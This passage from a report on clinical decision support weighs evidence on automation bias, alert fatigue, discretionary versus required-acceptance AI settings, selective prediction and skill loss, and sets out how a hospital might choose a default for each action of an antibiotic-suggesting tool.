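| Rosbach and colleagues | Right answers that became wrong, out of all assisted estimates | 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right answers given up, out of cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong | 35% |
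| Cusacovich and colleagues | Diagnoses that matched the AI's, out of consultations where the AI was wrong | 56%, against 39% when the AI was hidden |

The useful rates for choosing a default are those that count only wrong outputs, because they can be combined with the error rate of the hospital's own tool. A rate out of all outputs already depends on the error rate of some other tool.

Randomizing which clinicians see planted errors gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored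 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice. Their top diagnosis was also correct less often (76.1% against 90.5%).

If these averages cover all six cases, the loss on the three with errors was presumably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may be larger still. The trial tested discretionary use, since nobody had to accept or reject the AI's advice, but it shows that trained physicians who are free to ignore a wrong answer often fail to recognise it.

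Clinicians also do not reliably reject recommendations they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Specialists may do better on familiar tasks. The same article cites research by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

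### Forcing a response

A hospital that worries about doctors ignoring a waiting draft may go further and stop them from working until they respond. A large study from Shanghai shows how strongly this can affect what they do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. Software there checks each prescription against fixed rules. In 2024 it flagged 123,914 of them, just under 5%, at three levels:

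| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

Forcing a response probably explains much of this difference, but not all of it. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and it presumably kept the strictest one for the clearest mistakes. A stopped prescription also counts as a success whether or not the rule was right. Doctors went ahead with 98% of the prescriptions that the software flagged as unsuited to the diagnosis, but the data can't show whether they were ignoring good advice or the rules were too crude.

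An **active choice** is a forced response in which the software preselects nothing and the clinician must pick an option. It doesn't always change what clinicians order. In the San Francisco team's earlier painkiller trial, making doctors choose whether to order an NSAID made no difference. The Shanghai warnings may have had more effect because they gave the doctor a specific objection to answer and appeared only when a prescription broke a rule, whereas the NSAID question appeared for every admission. This is a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways, but it fits what researchers know about alerts.

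### Why more prompts can mean less checking

Clinicians dismiss most drug alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic hospital whose new alert system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant on later review. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75%.

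At that hospital, about four of the 48 alerts mattered. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right 92% of the time. Reading them all, at ten seconds each, would have taken eight minutes per admission, and longer if the doctor checked any against the chart. False alarms can also make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the true warnings, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

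A new prompt therefore also makes existing prompts less effective. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Ancker and colleagues in which providers paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per visit. A team that adds a pop-up for its antibiotic tool will probably count the errors that the pop-up catches, but it is less likely to count the drug-interaction warning that the doctor dismisses a minute later.

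Requiring a doctor to confirm every suggestion from a good AI tool can wear down her attention, as alert fatigue does. Alert fatigue sets in because most warnings are wrong, but she may also stop checking carefully because she learns that most suggestions are right. In both cases, the same click is nearly always correct, so she has less and less reason to look before making it. Monitoring is needed to establish whether scrutiny actually declines over months of use.

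But a high override rate may reflect judgment about patients rather than carelessness. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain NSAIDs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts, with no significant change from year to year. They accepted 40% when the patient had a previous NSAID on record, and the study's counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. Many of those who overrode the alert may have judged the drug safe because the patient had already taken an NSAID without trouble, though that isn't always a safe inference.

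This alert also suggests that high override rates are avoidable. It appeared only for patients with a relevant genetic result and gave a reason that the prescriber was unlikely to know already.

### Designs that may make acceptance count

**Prompting only at disagreement.** If constant prompts wear out attention, one answer is to interrupt the doctor only when she and the AI disagree. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested a version of this. They randomised 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Every physician diagnosed ten written cases and rated their own confidence. They then saw a diagnosis and rationale from ChatGPT and, if it differed from theirs, could revise their answer. The groups differed only in what the software told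 them about responsibility:

| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 0.592 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 0.596 |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 0.496 |
| Cues about responsibility appear when the physician and the AI disagree | 0.717 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. The cues at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, and physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely in that group. In the equal-responsibility group, accuracy was lower than in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was clearly larger in the equal-responsibility group.

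With 24 physicians per group, the true benefit of the cues could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 points. The physicians diagnosed written vignettes adapted from a licensing exam, not real patients on a busy ward. Liu and Wu did not plant errors in the advice or report how accurate the AI was on its own, so it is unclear whether the cues helped physicians accept good advice, reject bad advice or both. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and disagreement groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, but their accuracy went in opposite directions. The researchers did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so they could not establish why. They also warn that alert fatigue could make the cues less effective over time.

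This design can't flag a mistake that the doctor and the AI both make. If the night doctor would have chosen the same penicillin herself, she sees no prompt.

Software can detect a disagreement between the doctor and the AI only if the doctor enters her own view. In the experiment, physicians entered a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. An ordinary order form that already shows a suggestion doesn't record what the doctor would have prescribed without it. Asking her to enter a drug first would fix that, but it would take time on every case and remove some of the convenience that hospitals buy these tools for.

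Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. All the participants in the dermatology and tumour-cell studies did this, and some still abandoned correct answers. Neither study compared this with showing the AI's answer first. The order in which clinician and AI judge a case belongs with the evidence on discretionary use.

**Requiring a reason.** The Shanghai hospital required a reason for prescriptions flagged at its warning level, and more than half of them never went ahead. But across all levels, the hospital stopped only 3% of prescriptions once a doctor had documented a reason, though many of those reasons may have been good. A pharmacist who was online could review the prescription, but the software issued it if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed about 1% of all flagged prescriptions.

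Requiring a reason adds effort and creates a record that someone could learn from if they read it. The reason is weaker evidence that the doctor thought about the decision, since a doctor can type "clinically indicated" for anything. Software also usually requires a reason only when the doctor rejects its advice. With an AI suggestion, this makes accepting easier than rejecting, which is the opposite of what is needed to reduce automation bias. The Shanghai results don't show what would happen if doctors had to give a reason for accepting.

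The dermatology study gives grounds for caution about showing sources beside the output to help clinicians check it. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it and 34% if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

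Sources seem to make an answer more persuasive, even when it is wrong. The numbers are small, and every doctor saw the sources, so the study can't show whether hiding them would have been better. Doctors who already found the answer convincing may also have been more likely to see support for it. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of another kind of explanation, based on highlighted images. Among the study's 457 clinicians, a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations gave no significant protection.

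Those sources were textbooks, guidelines and case reports. The patient's own record would differ because the doctor could use it to check whether a draft is true of this patient. The nearest evidence is the study of chronic disease reports, which paired charts with the report text. Its three physicians found that this helped them verify the report section by section but didn't make them faster. For the antibiotic tool, a useful line might read "No penicillin allergy in the allergy list; scanned letters not searched". This would show the doctor where to look, but nobody seems to have tested that kind of display with planted errors.

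*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing physicians how reliable an AI's output is. The 72 AI-trained physicians in the trial received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light showing the reliability of each piece of advice. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

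This is the most direct evidence that a change to the display can reduce the damage from wrong advice. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so physicians in effect got a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. If the other models make the same error as ChatGPT, the light may be green on a wrong answer. Given the same incomplete record, none of them would have detected the penicillin allergy.

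### Safeguard or somewhere to put the blame

Defenders of required acceptance can point to errors that it stops. Physicians deleted the invented splint, clinicians at Stanford discarded many of the worst drafts, and doctors in the dermatology study kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI gave a wrong one. Those errors would have gone further if the software had acted without them. A doctor who catches only half of the wrong orders still prevents a good deal of harm, and she can consider information the software doesn't have, such as what the patient tells her.

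The opposing view is that the setting mainly shifts blame to the doctor. The manufacturer can say that the output was only a draft, and the hospital can say that its doctor accepted it. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that meaningful oversight requires more than a clinician's presence. She also needs the knowledge to judge the output, the mental room to think about it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. The experiment on responsibility messages lends some support to the opposing view. Physicians who read that they were fully responsible did no better than the control group, although they should have if making them responsible improved their checking. How courts and regulators treat the doctor's signature is covered with each country's rules.

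Which view is right depends more on the output than on the setting. Asking a patient whether he is allergic to penicillin takes a few seconds and could reveal the mistake. The doctor has no comparable way to check a risk score a model calculated from hundreds of values, so accepting it adds little more than her name to the record. Required acceptance deserves the most confidence when the doctor has the information and time to verify the output and can reject it as easily as accept it.

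Before a hospital relies on this setting, the easiest condition to check is whether doctors have time to edit the drafts. At 4.5 minutes per draft note, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day needs an hour and a half for editing. Some of that replaces time she used to spend writing. But if her schedule gives all of her former writing time to more appointments, the hospital should not count her acceptance of a draft as a safety check.

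## Letting the clinician choose when to use the AI

When use is discretionary, the night doctor can form her own view of the patient before she sees the antibiotic tool's answer. The tool doesn't interrupt her or give her drafts to sign, and she keeps practising choosing antibiotics herself.

These advantages depend on her asking for help when she needs it. She is most likely to press the button when she feels unsure. If she is confident about a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, she has no reason to press it, even though a correct suggestion would help most in that case.

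### Four ways to leave the choice open

The software can hide its output until the clinician asks for it. *Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system* describes a system that used 30 fixed rules, not AI. The system's recommendation window was collapsed by default and showed only two letters of each item until the doctor moved the mouse over it. This design avoids interrupting the doctor, but two letters may not give a busy doctor much reason to look.

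Another option is to reveal the output only after the clinician has recorded her own judgement. She can then choose whether to apply it, but not when to see it. A third option is to let her switch the AI on case by case, for example by opening a patient's images in one viewer instead of another.

Finally, the software can list suggestions beside the order form with every box unchecked. In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues tested this with 43 physicians, who entered orders for five simulated hospital patients. They randomized whether each physician was offered machine-learning suggestions in each case. The 98% usage rate mentioned earlier comes from this simulation, but it is a percentage of cases, so it doesn't show how many of the displayed suggestions physicians used.

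The suggestions were popular, but a panel of clinicians rated the orders as about equally appropriate with and without the system. Physicians placed about 9% more orders with the suggestions and spent about the same time per case. Around 95% of them agreed that the system would be useful in their work, so a hospital that judged it by usage or satisfaction would have considered it a success even though the orders were about as appropriate without it.

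Use can also be much lower. In the trial in Pakistan, about 30% of physicians did not consult ChatGPT. That share could be higher on a real ward, where opening the tool takes time.

### Before or after the clinician's own judgement

The main argument for hiding the AI's answer at first is **anchoring**, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings, then saw the AI's answers and could revise.

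The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged it with a red triangle at 60% or above. A score just below that threshold means almost the same as one just above it, so a jump in the radiologists' diagnoses at the threshold shows the effect of the flag itself. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share who marked a finding as present rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who read the image first, it rose from 25% to 40%.

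Reading the images first therefore reduced the flag's influence. It also meant the radiologists benefited very little from the AI, although it was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not add time.

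Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on how often the AI is wrong. For findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues report that when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its answer from the start were 2 percentage points more accurate than those who read first (96% against 94%). When it was wrong, they were 4 points less accurate (62% against 66%). If *r* is the share of AI answers that are wrong, showing the AI from the start gains 2 × (1 − *r*) points and loses 4 × *r*. The gain is larger than the loss when the AI is wrong less than one third of the time.

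These differences could be due to chance, and the calculation treats every error as equally harmful, so one third is not a reliable threshold. But the calculation does explain how a design that reduces automation bias can still lower overall accuracy. The radiologists in this study also seemed to resist anchoring on findings that needed urgent care. Those who saw the AI output from the start marked flagged urgent findings about as often as those who first read the images without it (67% against 65%). The anchoring came mostly from less critical findings.

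A larger trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026), compared the two orders on written cases. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's and comment on where they disagreed. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as search engines, then saw the AI's analysis and decided whether to revise.

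| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI after the physician's own answer | 82% |
| AI before the physician's own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory. The groups also differed in more than the order, because physicians who answered first saw the comparison of the two analyses automatically, while the rest could choose whether to see it.

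The 75% in the table comes from the first answers of the same 43 physicians who later saw the AI, not from a separate control group, so some of their improvement could come from taking a second look at the case. After they revised their answers, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total).

These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. One likely reason is that the physicians got a written critique of their own answer, while the radiologists got a triangle and a percentage for each of 33 findings. The tasks differ too much to be sure that this explains the difference.

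In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of little use as a check on them. If a hospital wants independent judgements, the AI should complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer, even if the clinician sees the result later.

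### What radiologists did when they could choose

In PRAIM, a study of routine breast cancer screening in Germany, radiologists chose case by case whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram independently, as is standard in Germany, and each could use either an ordinary viewer or one with AI. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of the two used the AI viewer.

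The AI tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist because it classified them as clearly unsuspicious. For the most suspicious examinations, it had a "safety net" that stayed hidden while the radiologist read the images. The safety net appeared only if she judged them unsuspicious, and it then marked the worrying area and prompted her to reconsider.

During the study, users told the researchers that some radiologists were reading the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switching to the ordinary viewer for the rest. Nobody had planned for radiologists to choose cases this way. They did so because the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because annotations made in one viewer didn't display properly in another when colleagues met to discuss a case.

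This created a serious selection bias. Radiologists were using the AI more for women who probably had no cancer, so a simple comparison would make the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis plan and used simulated data to look for a method that could correct the bias. The one they chose works in three steps:

1. For each examination, estimate how likely it was that someone would read it with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it "normal".
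2. Give the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way, and little to those from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI.
3. Compare the weighted groups.

The correction changed the results a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI viewer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
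| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before weighting, the AI group had about 8% more detected cancers and 16% more recalls. After weighting, it had 17.6% more detected cancers (with a plausible range of 6% to 31%) and slightly fewer recalls. The main finding therefore depends on whether the weighting was right.

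There are good reasons to think the adjusted estimate was roughly right. Several other ways of adjusting gave similar results, and a placebo analysis, where the true effect should be zero, gave 0.8%. But the range around that figure was about −10% to +12%, so the test could not exclude a moderate leftover bias. The weighting also used only "normal" and "not normal" tags. If a radiologist switched viewers because the image looked worrying, the correction would not account for that, though this would probably make the AI look worse.

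Detecting more cancers may not save more lives. More than half of the increase was in DCIS, an early form that does not always become invasive, so some women may have had treatment they did not need. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds. Vara, which makes the system, employs at least one of the researchers.

The safety net adds to the evidence on letting clinicians judge first. It appeared in 2,233 examinations, fewer than 1% of those in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The veterinary radiologists had changed their minds in only 5% of disagreements. An alert that is rare, concerns a possible cancer and points to a place on the image is probably much harder to dismiss than one of dozens of routine flags. Only the follow-up can show how many of the rejected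 alerts were also right.

Any hospital that makes an AI tool optional will face the same selection problem on a smaller scale. Suppose patients whose doctors consulted the antibiotic tool recover more slowly than the others. The tool may be giving bad advice, or doctors may be consulting it for their sickest patients. Usage logs show how often doctors chose the tool, but not how those patients would have done without it. Making the tool available only in randomly chosen weeks would give a better answer.

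### When the software decides to stay silent

Software can also automate part of this choice through **selective prediction**, withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaving those decisions to the clinician. Developers usually evaluate this in simulations that assume a clinician who gets no output will perform exactly as she would without any AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. For the six AI cases, they were randomly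 assigned to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some. In the second group, the screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction.

The results below cover only the predictions marked for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
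| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments that wrong advice had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" failed to give a needed treatment as often as those who saw mostly wrong predictions, and clearly more often than clinicians working without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

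This happened under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and so could withhold every wrong prediction, which no real tool can do. Clinicians also had to confirm, before continuing, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". However, they were answering an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors, though it is unlikely to explain why missed treatments rose and unneeded ones did not.

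Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a missing output means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

### Why silence reassures

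Doctors are often right to relax a little when a tool gives no warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a dangerous drug allergy, and a tool flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 patients, it gives no warning for 20 who have the allergy and 855 who don't. A patient without a warning therefore has a 2.3% chance of being allergic, down from 10%.

A warning can also be missing because the tool is switched off, lacks the data it needs, or has withheld an uncertain answer. If the tool is switched off, the patient's risk is still 10%, and if it has withheld an answer, the risk could be higher, because the tool may tend to do so for difficult patients. A doctor who has learned over hundreds of ordinary shifts that no warning means little danger will assume the same here, unless the screen shows that the tool has not checked.

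In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians were told when the AI deferred, and they still missed more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken a deferral to mean the condition was absent, and that the predictions still on screen made other conditions come to mind more easily. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a doctor has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for another. Deferring on only some conditions would then be riskier than using no AI at all, because the visible outputs draw attention away from the missing ones.

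PRAIM's "normal" tag is explicit reassurance, and radiologists may have responded to it similarly. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. The tag may not have caused the difference, because unsuspicious images are probably quicker to read anyway and the study could not measure reading times without AI. Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal", but nobody yet knows how many they missed.

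This is a reason for the antibiotic tool to show different messages when it has checked and found no problem, when it could not check, and when nobody has switched it on. The experiment suggests that wording alone will not fully solve the problem. Asking the doctor to settle the specific question the tool left open, such as whether this patient has a penicillin allergy, may help more. But discretionary use was attractive because it avoided interruptions, and this would bring some of them back.

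### Does working without AI keep skills alive?

Supporters of discretionary use also argue that clinicians who sometimes work without the AI will keep their skills. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the live video of the bowel. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

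*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced this kind of AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

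A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the AI caused the decline in detection. The patients may have differed between the two periods, detection may vary with the season, or detection may already have been falling for other reasons. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI.

Later studies have mostly been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

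| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used the AI was statistically significant. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Of the 13 endoscopists, six got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

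The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were using AI for some patients but not others during the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. They also cite a study in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, a habit that could carry over to the next unaided examination.

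The Norwegian results cannot rule out a modest loss. Experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A decline in the odds of around 15% to 20% would fit both studies. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Among inexperienced endoscopists, ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden some loss.

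Two other studies are evidence against lasting harm. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists.

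This evidence does not show that making AI optional is enough to protect skills. The Polish endoscopists were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If the antibiotic tool is available every night, a doctor who ignores it half the time may still lose skill, and she may not notice until the tool is unavailable.

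## Choosing the default and writing it into a specification

No setting is best for every output, so a team has to choose a default for each action its software can take. One workable order is:

1. Name the task and the exact action.
2. Ask how much harm a wrong action could do, and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Ask how much time the clinician has.
4. Ask whether she could see the error from what is on the screen.
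5. Ask what happens to the patient if nobody uses the AI.
6. Choose the setting.
7. Record the reason in the hazard log, which lists foreseeable harms, their controls and the risk that remains.
8. Write requirements that a tester can pass or fail.

The questions come before any arithmetic because they can rule a setting out, however good its error count looks.

### Naming the action

NHS England, the body that oversees England's health service, advises hospitals to begin with a "solution-free problem definition" and to consider alternatives to decision support. An example of such a definition is "Patients with pneumonia wait too long for a suitable antibiotic." If they wait because the pharmacy closes at midnight, changing a default on an order form will not shorten the wait.

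The specification should describe the action with the same precision. "Antibiotic support" could mean a table of resistance rates or a finished prescription. "Creates an order for an intravenous antibiotic, with drug, dose and timing" is specific enough to choose a setting for. Sometimes it helps to split the task. At Cambridge University Hospitals, one of NHS England's examples, clinicians select the antibiotic for suspected sepsis themselves, and the system recommends the dose and frequency. A hospital that splits the task this way could choose one default for the drug and another for the dose.

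The description should include whatever the tool's output triggers automatically. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that a diagnostic tool can become a recommender if a hospital links it to a protocol that mandates a course of action. A tool that only labels an X-ray "probable pneumonia" is in effect prescribing if that label opens a form with the antibiotic already ticked.

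### Questions that can rule a setting out

**Severity and reversibility.** In the opinion article *Healthcare AI Governance*, Hughes (2026) argues that permissions for AI agents should depend on what damage an agent can do and whether anyone can undo it. Hospitals have tended to sort these permissions by how sensitive the data are. Reading a psychiatric history is sensitive but changes no treatment, while cancelling a heart drug involves little private information and could kill someone.

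Undoing an action also has a deadline. The night doctor can cancel an antibiotic order until the nurse gives the first dose. If the nurse usually gives it 40 minutes after the order and the doctor reads her notices every two hours, the order is irreversible in practice, even though the screen has a cancel button.

The team needs to know how long the patient can wait and how long the doctor has to check the draft. A patient with a severe infection can't wait for a draft that sits in a queue until morning. Required acceptance may still be suitable in such a case, but someone must find out quickly when a draft goes unanswered.

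For each likely error, the team should ask what the doctor would have to see to catch it. A dose that is too high for failing kidneys is visible if the form shows kidney function next to the dose. The pneumonia patient's allergy is hidden in a scanned letter. Requiring the doctor to accept each suggestion does little to prevent that kind of error, so the team would have to change what the screen shows, what the tool reads or what it may suggest.

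Without the AI, an experienced doctor may do the task nearly as well, or the task may not get done at all. The worse the alternative, the stronger the case for a default that lets the output take effect without extra effort.

The answers can differ a great deal within one product:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the doctor see the error? | Without the AI | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show local resistance rates | Small | Sometimes | She looks them up or does without | Discretionary use |
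| Order a kidney test for tomorrow | An unneeded blood sample | Yes | Easy to forget | Pre-selection |
| Start an antibiotic | Possibly fatal | Only if the record is complete | She chooses, with some errors | Required acceptance |
| Remind the ward to check culture results | An unneeded reminder | Yes | Easy to forget | Act unless stopped |

### Whether to recommend anything

A team can also decide that the tool should inform the doctor without recommending a treatment. Clinicians in Shared CAIRE, the British research project behind the paper by Lawton and colleagues, generally preferred this.

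The project had 21 National Health Service clinicians each hold simulated consultations with three patients, played by actors, about whether to start insulin or, in obstetrics, whether to have a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the "AI" outputs in advance. One version gave a recommendation that the clinician could accept or replace, which Lawton and colleagues describe as the prevalent model. Another showed only relevant information, such as the risk of the womb rupturing, and a third gave both.

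Clinicians liked having the figures and showing them to patients. They objected to recommendations partly on clinical grounds, because the tool gave a black-and-white answer to a complicated case or took no account of a woman's traumatic previous birth. Some said they would have needed extra time to find out where a surprising recommendation came from.

The clinicians also worried about blame, and all of them expected to be liable if the patient came to harm. A doctor who wrongly rejects a recommendation has to explain why, so she may protect herself by following advice she disagrees with. Lawton and colleagues call this "algorithmic deference". It differs from automation bias because the doctor has noticed the problem. Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals use only tools that provide information until product liability law changes.

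In one version, the AI talked to the patient first and agreed a decision with them. The clinician could then approve the decision or call the patient in for an ordinary consultation. This was meant to save time, but every clinician who got this version called the patient in. They had not been part of the conversation, and none would approve it based only on what was on the screen.

These are preferences, and the project did not compare how many errors clinicians made with each version. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to recommendations, because in one scenario for each specialty the scripted recommendation contradicted clinical guidance, and in another it oversimplified the case. The version without recommendations could not make these mistakes. Clinicians might have thought better of a recommender that was usually right.

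Clinicians' preferences still matter when choosing the default, because clinicians can stop using a tool they find burdensome. This is the "off switch" in the paper's title. For the antibiotic tool, showing information alone would avoid steering the doctor towards penicillin, but would also lose the benefit of every correct suggestion. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often the suggestions are right.

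### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year for whom the antibiotic tool could make a suggestion. The tool is wrong in 4% of cases, and doctors working without it are wrong in 8%. These figures and the ones below are invented. Real catch rates are uncertain, as the evidence on each setting shows.

Doctors change the total number of errors by catching some wrong suggestions and by spoiling some right ones, either replacing them with something worse or leaving them unanswered. Suppose that with pre-selection, doctors catch half of the 400 wrong suggestions and spoil 2% of the 9,600 right ones. Then 200 wrong suggestions get through and doctors spoil 192 right ones, for a total of 392 errors.

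In general, for *N* cases:

errors = *N* × [*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*]

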